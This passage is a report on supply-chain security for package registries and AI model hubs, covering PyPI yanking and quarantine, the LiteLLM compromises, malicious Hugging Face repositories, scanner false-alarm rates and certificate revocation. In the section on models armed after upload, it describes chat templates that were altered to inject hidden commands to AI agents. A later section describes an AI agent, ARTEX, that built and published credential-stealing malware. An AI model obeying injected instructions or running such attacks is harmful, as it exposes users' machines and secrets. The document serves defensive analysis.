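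### Yanking

Deprecation leaves a release fully available, which is too weak if the release is broken. Deletion stops new users from getting it but also breaks the software of people who had worked around the fault. Yanking is a compromise that *PEP 592* (Stufft, 2019) defined for Python.

The index still lists the yanked file but marks it as yanked, with an optional reason. An installer must skip the file if another version satisfies the request. Suppose a project has versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and its owner yanks 1.2. A user who asks for the newest version gets 1.1. A program that requires exactly 1.2 can still get it, and the installer should print a warning, which can include the reason. A user who asks for "1.2 or later" will probably get an error, because only the yanked version fits and the user didn't ask for exactly 1.2.

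Stufft wanted a person's attempt to install a yanked release to fail, as if the file were gone, but a computer repeating an earlier instruction to install it to succeed. An installer may treat any request for one exact version as an earlier instruction, or only a request for a version recorded in a lock file. It may also refuse yanked files altogether.

Owners can reverse a yank and repeat it. The standard applies yanks to individual files, but PyPI's *Yanking* says owners there can yank only whole releases. It advises yanking a release that can't be installed, breaks a promise of compatibility or contains a security hole. Mirrors may leave out yanked files, but they must keep the mark on any they copy.

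Rust has the same mechanism. According to *cargo-yank(1)*, yanking a version deletes no data but prevents new projects from using it. Projects with an existing lock file can still use it. On RubyGems, Ruby's package registry, yanking a release does delete it.

Yanking is a poor response to malware. If a program's lock file records the malicious version, the package manager will keep installing it, and that program's users most need protection. The package's owner can also reverse a yank, so an attacker who has taken over the owner's account could do the same.

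### Why PyPI added quarantine

Until 2024, PyPI administrators' main tool against malware was to delete the whole project, often with a ban on reusing its name. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* explains that deletion is practically permanent, because rebuilding a project's database records is slow and difficult, and staff do so only in severe emergencies. Deleting an honest author's project by mistake would do lasting harm, so administrators had to be sure before they acted. People could keep installing the malware during the investigation. PyPI had one full-time security employee, and the other administrators were volunteers who might be asleep or away.

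A mistaken quarantine is easy to undo. When PyPI quarantines a project, it stops listing the project's files, so ordinary installers can't download them, and the owner can't change the project. The owner, PyPI's administrators and security researchers can see the status, but only an administrator can lift the quarantine or permanently delete the project. Woodruff and Tuesca call quarantine a "strengthened yank" because even a request for an exact version fails. PyPI kept the controls simple enough to use on a phone, since reports often arrive at night or during holidays.

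PyPI administrators quarantined about 140 projects from August 2024 to the end of that year. They cleared one and removed the others. The cleared project contained deliberately unreadable code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner fixed it after the administrators got in touch. Since they cleared only one, the administrators were apparently still quarantining projects they were already fairly sure about. These figures show that they rarely blocked an honest project, but are little evidence of how well quarantine works on doubtful reports, the main reason for having it.

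### Quarantine without an administrator

PyPI then planned to quarantine projects automatically once it had "enough credible reports". Approved security researchers, whom PyPI calls Observers, could already send reports directly from their own software. Other logged-in users could use a button on the project's page, which PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) introduced to replace reports by email. PyPI requires the login so that it can track who reports what and prevent abuse.

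PyPI's first idea was to require reports from two Observers, or from one Observer and one ordinary user, with all ordinary users' reports counting as one. Accounts are free, so if 20 complaints from anyone were enough, a competitor with 20 accounts could take a popular package offline, and every program that installs it would fail. A model hub would run the same risk, since most of the fake Privacy Filter's likes came from accounts that looked machine-made.

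Some version of the automatic system was running by March 2026, and PyPI promised a later post about it. The latest posts on the PyPI blog in early December did not include one.

### LiteLLM and Telnyx, March 2026

In March 2026 attackers published malicious releases of two established packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx (the Python library of a phone and messaging company). They had compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically when preparing releases, and used it to steal the credentials for publishing on PyPI. The malicious releases collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package with a misleading name, but these releases reached people who already trusted the packages.

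PyPI published the timeline of both attacks:

| | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |
| What led to the quarantine | 13 reports from users, which sped up the review | Reports from trusted reporters, which triggered it automatically |

The automatic quarantine was slower than the one that followed users' reports. PyPI doesn't explain the difference, but an automatic rule takes effect only after enough trusted people notice the problem, and LiteLLM probably had many more users looking at it. Automation removes the wait for an administrator but doesn't shorten the time before the first report, which was more than an hour in both cases.

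PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute, so the malicious versions were downloaded at about 46 per cent of the normal rate for all versions. An installer takes the newest release unless something in the request prevents it. PyPI concluded that 40 to 50 per cent of installations did not restrict the version and so fetched the latest one.

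That share is an estimate, because the weekly range implies a normal rate of about 1,500 to 2,000 downloads a minute, and the true rate at that hour may have been different. There were also fewer than 119,000 victims. A participant in *liteLLM compromised?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, pointed out that many of the downloads in such figures come from mirrors that copy every package, sometimes repeatedly.

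Accounts of the LiteLLM attack also differ on how long it lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes before the quarantine, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives roughly three hours. PyPI's figure is the most believable, because PyPI runs the index and imposed the quarantine. The download count also suggests that the attack lasted longer than 40 minutes, since 119,000 downloads in that time would be almost 3,000 a minute, far more than LiteLLM's normal rate for all its versions.

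### The second LiteLLM attack

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with stronger security checks. On 21 October 2026, that process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, according to LiteLLM's later reports. The attacker had gained control of three engineers' GitHub accounts. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes how the attacker used one account to change the process and start the release, a second to approve it, and a third to delete records that investigators would have used. Because LiteLLM's own process signed the release, the signature did not prove it was safe. One clue was in the container image's build records, which listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm".

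The Italian site TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reported that security companies detected the attack within six minutes. The release stayed on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, so people could still install it for more than an hour and a half after detection. In March, detecting the malware and acting on the reports contributed about equally to the delay. In October, nearly all of the delay came after detection, which suggests that faster scanners would help less than connecting scanners directly to a quarantine.

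PyPI's removal also had no effect on Docker images that contained the same release. Docker registries served them for nearly an hour longer, until 14:20, under labels that included "latest". The same can happen when a model is on two hubs, because each hub has to withdraw its own copy.

### One release or the whole project

When PyPI designed quarantine, it considered blocking individual releases but decided against it because this would have complicated the system for a rare case, a mature project with one bad new release. PyPI accepted that this might happen and said it would watch for it, and it later happened with LiteLLM.

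Blocking the whole project also stopped people from installing the earlier, clean versions. In *Deployment Build Error*, on the support forum of the application-hosting company Railway, wendyrachel described following the advice to pin LiteLLM to 1.82.6, the last safe version, but the installer found no versions. Another user suggested fetching 1.82.6 from GitHub. PyPI estimated that more than half of LiteLLM's installations were getting older versions when the quarantine began, and many of those users had done what security advisers recommend.

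It makes sense to block the whole project at first, because an attacker who controls its account can upload another malicious release as soon as the first is removed. Quarantine stops all uploads. Until recently, the attacker could also have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release, so blocking only the newest version might have left other malicious files online.

In July 2026 PyPI stopped anyone, including attackers, from adding files to a release more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). Projects had sometimes uploaded files late to support a new version of Python, but only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had done so for Python 3.14 after the 14-day mark. PyPI knew of no attack that had used late uploads. The rule makes narrower quarantines safer, because administrators can now assume that every file in an old release was uploaded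 in its first two weeks.

A narrower quarantine would still need to block uploads to the whole project. The current standard can't express that combination, because each project has exactly one status and "quarantined" means that all its files are unavailable. Woodruff and Tuesca considered allowing several statuses at once but rejected the idea because installers would need rules for combining them.

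Model hubs could decide based on the owner's record. If a new account has one suspicious repository, the hub could block the whole repository, since this would inconvenience few honest users and the older revisions can't be trusted either. Mir2k's older files, for example, already contained the hidden program. If an established laboratory's account is stolen, the hub could freeze the repository and block only the revisions uploaded since the theft, so programs that request an older revision by its hash keep working.

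### Response times and staff

PyPI removed 38 projects in 2017 for malware, spam and similar abuse, about 500 in 2020 and roughly 12,000 in 2022, according to its *Inbound Malware Volume Report*. In 2023, four administrators shared one email address for reports. Between March and mid-August, the address received 1,303 email threads, and the administrators dealt with most of them within about eight hours. They sometimes overlooked a report, so they switched to software that assigns each one to a person.

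In 2025 PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports. PyPI (2025) states that it handled 66 per cent of them within four hours and 92 per cent within 24, and that the slowest took four days. At least 160 therefore took longer than a day. The 2023 figures measure the length of email conversations, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2025 figures.

The percentages give every report the same weight, though one popular package can matter more than hundreds of obscure ones. Administrators dealt with LiteLLM 72 minutes after the first report, well within the four-hour band. If they had taken the full four hours, at 780 downloads a minute, people would have downloaded the malware almost 190,000 times after the first warning. A hub that publishes response times should also publish the number of downloads between the first report and the block.

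As of May 2026, Mike Fiedler was PyPI's only full-time safety employee, and a handful of volunteer administrators and outside reporters did the rest of the work (Python Developer Tooling Handbook (2026)). The crates.io team is also small and mostly volunteer, and Bieniek writes that it relies on users to report malicious packages because it can't watch every upload. Quarantine suits such teams because a volunteer can block a package immediately and leave the investigation for later.

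### Counterparts on model hubs

Model hubs have rough equivalents for several of these states, but they lack a shared set of machine-readable statuses. On Hugging Face, for example, the owner of a faulty model can restore the earlier files on the main branch. Programs that fetch the model by name then get the restored files, but programs that request the faulty revision by its hash still get the faulty ones. This works much like a yank, except that nothing marks the revision as faulty, so the people who depend on it get no warning.

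Hugging Face also lets owners delete a repository no matter how many people use it, as npm did before the left-pad incident. Fine-tunes would still work after a deletion, but adapters and programs that fetch the parent by name would fail. If a hub copied npm's dependency rule, a stranger could upload an adapter just to stop the owner from deleting the original. Deletion limits based on a model's age and use would be harder to exploit, though owners would need a quick exception for weights they had published by accident.

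| Package state | Nearest equivalent on a model hub | What hubs lack |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecated | On Hugging Face, the owner can name a newer model, and the old model's page links to it | A warning in the program that downloads the files |
| Archived | A note in the model card | A status that blocks changes and that programs can read |
| Yanked | The owner restores older files on the main branch | A mark on the bad revision, with a reason, and a warning to anyone who requests it |
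| Quarantined | The hub disables access to the repository | A standard status that separates suspicion from a final decision, and a way to block only some revisions |
| Deleted by the owner | The owner deletes the repository | Limits based on the model's age and use |
| Deleted by the registry | A takedown | A standard reason that programs can read |
| Closed to new files after 14 days | A commit hash always identifies the same files | Nothing, for users who request the hash |

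## Finding and removing malicious model repositories

When Hugging Face's scanners detect a malicious repository, they put a warning on its page but leave the files available. Staff can disable the repository so that nobody can download from it. The scanners usually work within minutes, but in most of the publicised cases they detected nothing, and the repository stayed up until an outside researcher found it.

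### From upload to removal

Every change a user saves to a repository starts a scan. The basic scanner is ClamAV, an antivirus program that looks for known malware, and Cisco provides an updated version for the hub. In July 2026 Hugging Face promised to scan every file. By 29 November the promise covered only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German article on malicious models. A user had asked in the forum thread *ClamAV* how the company handled larger files, since the program can't scan them. Many of the language models that people run at home exceed the limit, even in quantized form.

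A scan can also take much longer than the few minutes that Hugging Face's documentation mentions. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake model that had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times when a researcher found it in March. Some of the hub's scanners had reported no issue, and others still had the file in their queue. The malicious file was only about 10 kilobytes, so its size doesn't explain the delay.

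If a scanner flags a file, users see a warning and Hugging Face advises the repository's owner to delete the file. This suits an honest author who saved a model in a risky format, but the owner of a malicious repository is the attacker. The documentation includes no deadline for the owner, no explanation of when staff will step in and no commitment to notify people who have already downloaded the file. Deleting the file may not be enough, because earlier revisions still contain it unless the owner rewrites the repository's history.

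Users can also report a repository, and the report can appear as a public thread on its page. In *Illegal or restricted content*, Lionhearrtt reported a 44-byte GGUF file as suspicious. The file's author replied that it demonstrated a bug in llama.cpp's Python code and that the repository was clearly labelled as security research. Lionhearrtt answered, "My mistake." A public thread lets an honest author correct an error quickly, but it also lets an attacker see that someone has noticed the repository. Researchers can avoid alerting the attacker by writing to the company's security team, as the finder of the fake Qwen2 model did.

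### Why a warning doesn't stop downloads

In *About unsafe file on hugging face*, Harsh12 asked whether Hugging Face might close an account because a scanner had marked a 485-megabyte recommendation model as unsafe. Someone replied that the mark was just a warning to users and the repository's owner. In April 2025, about a month after nono31's *malicious-models-repo* was uploaded, its page carried a notice that scanners had found six unsafe files, but it still listed them.

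Hubs have good reasons to keep some flagged files online. Researchers need samples to test scanners, and Hugging Face's documentation links to a repository with an infected file as an example. Scanners also give conflicting results. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that Hugging Face can mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's product does not, and vice versa.

A warning on a web page only helps people who visit the page. In an early review of Hugging Face's pickle scanner, Protect AI found that the site showed its warning banner inconsistently, and that a program could download and load a flagged model without any warning. Hugging Face's scanning page still doesn't mention a warning in the download software.

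The library could instead refuse flagged files unless the caller explicitly accepts them. Researchers could still download malicious samples to study, and a server that reloads its models overnight would not silently fetch a flagged one. But false alarms would break programs that load harmless files, so this design would work only if false alarms were rare.

### Models armed after upload

Düzgün's scan of the whole hub on 26 November 2026, published under the name Malspark, found five malicious repositories among 3,273,389. All five contained GGUF models. By the next day Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of them. ThreatRoundup reported that 1,946 were of two models from the account Mir2k and 482 were of three from the account timdedid.

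The timdedid models targeted AI agents, programs that let a model act on a computer. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the chat template added a hidden instruction to download and run a script. The attack would work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

The account Mir2k hid a Windows program in its files and later changed their chat templates so that users would receive the command to start it. KIberblick and Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, both date the uploads to 22 and 24 November, so the files were online for two to four days before the account changed the templates on 26 November. According to Faisal, it rewrote them twice that day, about nine hours apart.

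A hub that scanned only new repositories would have missed this change. Hugging Face scans at every change, but Faisal reports that antivirus engines and pickle scanners did not flag the live files in Düzgün's tests. Scanning again helps only if the scanner can recognise the new danger, which here was a few lines of text in the template.

The hub could have caught Mir2k at two points. The check for unread data would have caught the first upload, before the trigger existed. Later, the hub could have compared the old and new templates and sent the added instruction to a reviewer. Many honest publishers correct their templates, so a change alone is weak evidence, but a change that makes the model begin every answer with the same command is much stronger evidence.

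Scanners also need to check old files against new detection rules. Hugging Face's documentation mentions only repository changes as a trigger for scans, so a file that nobody edits might never be checked against a rule that the company adds later. JFrog, by contrast, rescans public models every few hours and continuously updates its list of malicious ones.

Hugging Face had known about template attacks for more than a year. Pillar Security told it and LM Studio about them in June 2025, and both replied that they did not consider this a direct vulnerability and that users had to vet their models (TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face*), although most users never see the template.

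Mir2k's account might also have attracted attention. It was new, and Düzgün found that it had already created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected companies to release, such as "Qwen4-27B". Scanners had nothing to check in those repositories, but when someone unconnected to the companies reserves the names of their future models, that is a reason to look at the account's other uploads.

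By 28 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy. They had been downloaded 2,807 times, 379 more than when Düzgün published the report. Some of the later downloads may have come from researchers collecting samples. The count doesn't measure how many computers the attackers infected, because Mir2k's program ran only if somebody executed the command. One of the timdedid files was still available on Ollama after Hugging Face had acted.

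### An AI agent that published malware

Two days before Düzgün's scan, a new account published a model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". Instead of weights, its files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. JFrog traced the upload to ARTEX, an AI agent built to attack computer systems, which was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) details JFrog's analysis. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

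Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the malicious code sent that machine's secrets to a repository on Hugging Face. The secrets included the agent's key for the language model and a database password, which let JFrog tell what had built the model.

The agent then published nine malformed repositories to test how a loading program would handle them. Five hours after publishing the first model, the account, by then renamed, published a second model, "mistral-7b-utterance", which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day: the two models, the nine tests and two repositories for stolen data. JFrog found no sign that the malware had stolen data from anyone else.

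Same-day removal is fast, but the account kept publishing for five hours after its first malicious upload. If malware is confirmed in an upload, it makes sense to freeze the whole account while staff check its other repositories. The freeze has to be tied to the account's permanent ID number, because this account changed its name during the attack.

The second model also shows a limit of scanners that focus on weights. A pickle scanner finds nothing in a repository without weights, though the repository may still contain Python code that runs when a user loads the model. A repository that is described as holding a 7-billion-parameter model but contains only scripts is easy to detect. Some honest authors upload code first and weights later, so the hub could label the repository incomplete and keep programs from loading it until a reviewer has read the code.

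The first model had three ways to run its code, and updated software blocked two of them. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, block the malicious pickle files by default, and Hugging Face's Transformers library runs chat templates in a sandbox. The third worked only if the user allowed the repository's own code to run.

### Campaigns that return after removal

In January 2026 attackers used Hugging Face to distribute malware unrelated to AI models. The security company Bitdefender discovered the campaign, which TechRadar describes in *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware*. A fake antivirus app called TrustBastion showed users a warning that their phones were infected and a prompt to install an update. The update came from a Hugging Face repository and contained spyware that could take screenshots and steal login details for payment services.

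The repository received more than 6,000 changes in less than a month, and TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026) reported thousands of variants of the malware. After the hub removed the repository, another appeared under the name "Premium Club" with new icons and the same malicious code.

Removing a repository stops an attack only at that address. A list of banned hashes would not have helped much against thousands of variants, but the pattern of activity was unusual. Few honest model authors change a repository every seven minutes for weeks or need to distribute Android apps from it. A hub could limit how often a new account may publish app files, with little effect on people who share models.

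A larger campaign followed in late November. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog found 3,501 malicious Spaces and 201 model repositories. Spaces are small applications that Hugging Face hosts alongside models. The pages offered cheats for the game Roblox and led visitors through GitHub to malware that stole passwords. JFrog identified at least three waves and believes the attackers expected each to last only a couple of days. Hugging Face disabled the Spaces after JFrog reported them.

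If attackers plan for removal within two days, a hub can reduce their return by acting within hours. It can also close their accounts, which are harder to replace than pages. The 3,501 Spaces came from just 175 accounts, an average of 20 each. The attackers created all of the pages on one day, but most of the accounts dated from the previous year, so an account's age is poor evidence of honesty unless the account also has a record of real activity.

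### How long malicious files stay online

Researchers have found malicious models on Hugging Face for years. According to the Ars Technica article *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), in early 2024 JFrog found about 100 models that performed hidden, unwanted actions when loaded. The hub had detected none of them. Most seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. JFrog considered ten "truly malicious" because loading them compromised the user's security. One gave a remote computer full control of the user's device.

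A year later the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious pickle models that had apparently been online for more than eight months. The hub's pickle scanner had hit an error on the damaged files and had not reported their dangerous functions. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) adds that Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner. An unfinished scan is not evidence that a file is safe, so a hub should show it to users as a failure.

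Fraudulent web pages on the hub have lasted even longer. On 16 October 2026 Aikido Security reported 42 phishing pages on Spaces, which imitated brands such as Microsoft and PayPal to collect passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that 23 of them were more than a year old. All were offline by 29 October.

| Case | Time online before discovery | Time from report or publication to removal |
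|---|---|---|
| Two pickle models, 2025 | More than eight months | Not published |
| Fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | Three days | Not published |
| 42 phishing pages, October 2026 | More than a year for 23 of them | At most 13 days |
| ARTEX agent's repositories, November 2026 | Hours | Same day |
| Five GGUF repositories, November 2026 | Up to five days | About a day |

Hugging Face seems to act within days, and sometimes within hours, once it has a specific report, but discovery is much less predictable. These cases can't show how often the hub's own scanners succeed, because outside researchers publish what they find, while files that staff remove quietly are rarely written about. Hugging Face could show how often they do by publishing how many malicious repositories it removes, who found each one and how many downloads each had.

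### False alarms and automatic takedown

A hub could shorten the delay by disabling a repository as soon as a scanner flags it, but malicious repositories are so rare that even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms.

Hugging Face had 226,310 GGUF repositories when Düzgün scanned it, and five were malicious. A scanner that caught all five but wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the honest ones would flag about 226 honest repositories, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

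In general, if there are N repositories, n of them malicious, and the scanner catches a share s of the malicious ones and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of alarms that are right is

ns / (ns + (N − n)f).

With N = 226,310, n = 5 and s = 1, the result depends heavily on f:

| False-alarm rate | Honest repositories flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,263 | 0.2% |
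| 0.1% | 226 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 23 | 18% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 69% |

For half its alarms to be correct, the scanner could flag no more than about one clean repository in 45,000. To be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate was that low, a tester would need to run it on about 136,000 clean repositories without a false alarm.

The 0.1 per cent rate is an assumption, and there may be more malicious models than the five Düzgün found. More would improve the result, but not by enough. An older study, cited in trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, found 91 malicious models among 705,000, or about one in 7,700. At that rate, about 11 per cent of the same scanner's alarms would be correct.

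Scanners in use flag far more than one model in a thousand. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI had found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of more than 4 million models, or about 1.3 per cent. If the older study's rate applied to the same 4 million, around 500 would be malicious, so removing every flagged model would take down roughly 100 for each malicious one. "Suspicious" is a broad category, and many of these flags may correctly identify a risky format, but that alone does not justify a takedown.

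Package repositories faced this problem earlier. In *Bad Snakes*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2023) tested malware scanners for Python packages and found false-alarm rates between 15 and 97 per cent. PyPI's administrators told them that even 0.1 per cent would be too high, given the number of new releases. The tools have changed since then, but with so many releases, even a low rate still produces many false alarms.

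A scanner this inaccurate is unsuitable for deciding which repositories are malicious, but it can still be very useful for choosing which ones people should review. In the 0.1 per cent example, a reviewer who picks GGUF repositories at random finds a malicious one about once in 45,000 tries, while a reviewer who checks only those that raised alarms finds one in every 46. At 20 minutes each, all 231 alarms would take 77 hours to review, about two weeks' work for one person. At the same alarm rate, scanning all 3.27 million model repositories would produce about 3,300 alarms, which would take about 1,100 hours to review.

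After that first pass, there would be less to check. The hub had about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026, so it has gained roughly 220 a day since then. A scanner with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag one new repository about every five days. Changes to existing repositories would add more false alarms, but a small team could probably check every GGUF alarm within a day.

The hub could automatically block any upload whose hash matches a file that staff have already confirmed as malware, since the only likely mistake is an error in the list of known hashes. It could also block files automatically when a trusted researcher supplies the hash, with a quick review afterwards, since a bad report would otherwise keep a legitimate model offline.

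For weaker evidence, the hub could require two scanners to agree. If the second one independently flagged 1 per cent of honest repositories, only about two of the 226 false alarms would remain. But scanners tend to wrongly flag the same unusual files, so the improvement would be smaller. The hub would also miss anything that either scanner missed.

The hub can also limit automatic blocks to groups where malware is more common. Suppose new accounts own 2 per cent of GGUF repositories, about 4,500, including all five malicious ones. The same scanner would then flag four or five harmless repositories as well as the five malicious ones, so about half its alarms would be right. At that error rate, a temporary block that staff can quickly lift, like PyPI's quarantine, might be acceptable, especially for repositories that few people use. Staff should review a popular model from an established publisher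 before blocking it, because a mistaken block would break many programs.

Attackers would adapt by using older accounts, as the game-cheat campaign did. The hub could consider an account's history of real uploads instead of its age, but a stolen account has a real history too. When an established account suddenly behaves differently, for example by adding a load-time script to a model that never had one, the hub could hold the new revision for review and keep serving the old one.

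## Warning people who already hold a copy

When Hugging Face disabled the five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün reported in November 2026, it stopped new downloads from the site, but people who already had copies could still run them.

Hugging Face's download library stores each file in a local cache and reuses it for later requests. If a program requests an exact revision that is already in the cache, the library doesn't contact the hub, so the program gets no notice of a takedown. Developers also copy models into container images, company servers and products, and the hub has no record of where those copies go.

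To trace how far such models spread, Nguyen, Le and Babar searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged as unsafe (*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, 2026). They found 3,757 of the names (22.1 per cent) in 5,040 code repositories. Some of those repositories also produced software packages, mostly container images. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 Spaces and had 24 fine-tunes.

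These numbers overstate the danger, since a flag may only indicate a risky file format and a program that names a model may never be run. The most frequently mentioned model was one of Hugging Face's own test files. The team's stronger finding came from 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None of the recurring patterns in how these files loaded models included a check of the model's origin or integrity, so a warning on a model's page would not have changed what the programs did.

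### How browsers learn that a certificate is bad

Web browsers have faced a similar problem for decades. A secure website presents browsers with a certificate, which links the site's domain to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, such as Let's Encrypt, checks who controls the domain and signs the certificate. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the site, and the authority can't take the certificate back. It can only revoke it, by announcing that browsers should stop trusting it.

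The oldest way to announce that certificates have been revoked is a certificate revocation list, a signed file of their serial numbers. The roughly 3,000 active lists total 300 megabytes, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, so no browser downloads all of them every day.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) avoids the large download by having the browser ask the authority about one certificate while connecting to the site. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt was handling about 340 billion of these requests a month at its peak in 2025. Each request showed the authority which website a particular internet address was visiting. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep this information, but Aas notes that the law could compel an authority to collect it. The requests also delayed connections in Firefox by a median of 100 milliseconds.

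When no answer came, most browsers treated the certificate as good, a practice called soft-fail, because otherwise an outage at one authority would have made all its customers' websites unreachable. The check is meant to protect users from attackers who intercept their traffic to impersonate a website, but such an attacker can usually block the status request too, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

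A stricter scheme, OCSP Must-Staple, had the website attach a recent signed status to its certificate, and browsers that supported the scheme rejected the connection without one. Few website owners adopted it because, as Helme explains in *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025*, they didn't want their site's availability to depend on a server they didn't control. Many Macs had the same problem in November 2020, when programs were slow to open because macOS was checking the developers' certificates at launch and an Apple server was overloaded.

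Firefox now uses a system called CRLite to download a compressed set of all revoked certificates in advance. It updates the set every 12 hours, downloading an average of 300 kilobytes a day. The browser looks up each certificate on the user's computer, so the check doesn't reveal which sites the user visits and still works if a connection is blocked.

The compression uses a filter, a small table that finds every revoked certificate but also wrongly matches some valid ones. Public logs list the certificates that authorities issue, so Mozilla can work out the wrong matches beforehand and build a second table that separates them from the revoked certificates. Google chooses about 1 per cent of revocations for Chrome's equivalent, CRLSets, which takes up 600 kilobytes. Mozilla argues for covering every revocation because about half have no stated reason, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous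 ones.

A model hub could distribute its revocations the same way, without the compression. A SHA-256 hash, which hubs commonly use for large files, takes up 32 bytes. If each of the 16,977 models in Nguyen and colleagues' study had one bad file, the hashes would total about 540 kilobytes. The hub should give a reason for every entry from the start, since certificate authorities' failure to give reasons has made their lists harder to use.

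### Shorter lifetimes

The certificate industry is also relying less on revocation. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates. All four browser and software companies that voted were in favour, as were 25 of the 30 authorities, and the other five abstained. Hicks, in *47-Day TLS Certificates*, gives the schedule as of November 2026:

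| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | How long an authority may reuse its check of who controls the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 (now in force) | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that certificate status services are unreliable, while browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. Expiry needs no message, so a stolen certificate stops working on its last day even if the authority never learns of the theft.

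Certificate authorities are phasing out OCSP at the same time. The Forum made it optional in August 2023, and Let's Encrypt switched its service off on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists. Google's certificate authority postponed its removal of OCSP to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (Google Trust Services' *OCSP Support Update* (2025)).

A hub can put an expiry date on its statements about a model file, such as a grade or a list of known bad hashes. Software that checks the date will detect when its information is out of date. The hub can't make the weights expire, because anyone with the file can keep running it.

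### Limiting the damage from a stolen key

A revocation list can be trusted only if the key that signs it is secure. In August 2008, attackers broke into the server that signed Fedora's packages. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes how Fedora then sent its users a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the attackers might have had. Around the same time, attackers used one of Red Hat's systems to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins. Red Hat believed that the attackers hadn't obtained the key itself, but it had no secure way to make customers' computers reject the malicious packages.

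Samuel and colleagues responded with The Update Framework, a design for distributing software that stays safe when attackers steal some of its keys. It gives each task to a separate role with its own keys:

- The root role states which keys the other roles use. Its keys stay offline, and the user's software comes with a copy of the matching public keys.
- The targets role lists the hash and size of every file that users may install.
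- The snapshot role records the current version of each of these listings, so that nobody can combine an old listing with a new one.
- The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest. An automated server does this, so its key has to be online.

A role can require several signatures. Suppose the targets role has five keys and requires signatures from three, and each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least three keys is about one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single key. The risk would be higher if the keys were on the same network or the keyholders used the same email system.

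The signed files also have expiry dates. An attacker who controls the server could otherwise keep sending an old listing, so that users never hear of a security fix. When the listing is past its date, the update should stop with an error, according to an early version of the client's instructions in Nmap's *TUF client spec*. These rules limit what an attacker can do:

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
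|---|---|
| The server, but no keys | Withhold updates, until the timestamp expires and users' software notices |
| The timestamp key as well | Hide updates for longer, until the other listings expire |
| The snapshot key as well | Also offer a combination of listings that never belonged together |
| Enough targets keys as well | Install malicious files on users' computers |
| Enough root keys | Replace all the other keys, so that recovery has to go through another channel |

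The most likely attack on a hub's revocation list is to hide a recent entry, and the expiry date limits how long that can work. The separation of roles is harder to apply to the models themselves, because users upload new ones all day and staff can't approve each with an offline key. Publishers can sign their own files instead. The Update Framework allows this by letting the targets role delegate part of its authority to others.

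### Advisories and the tools that read them

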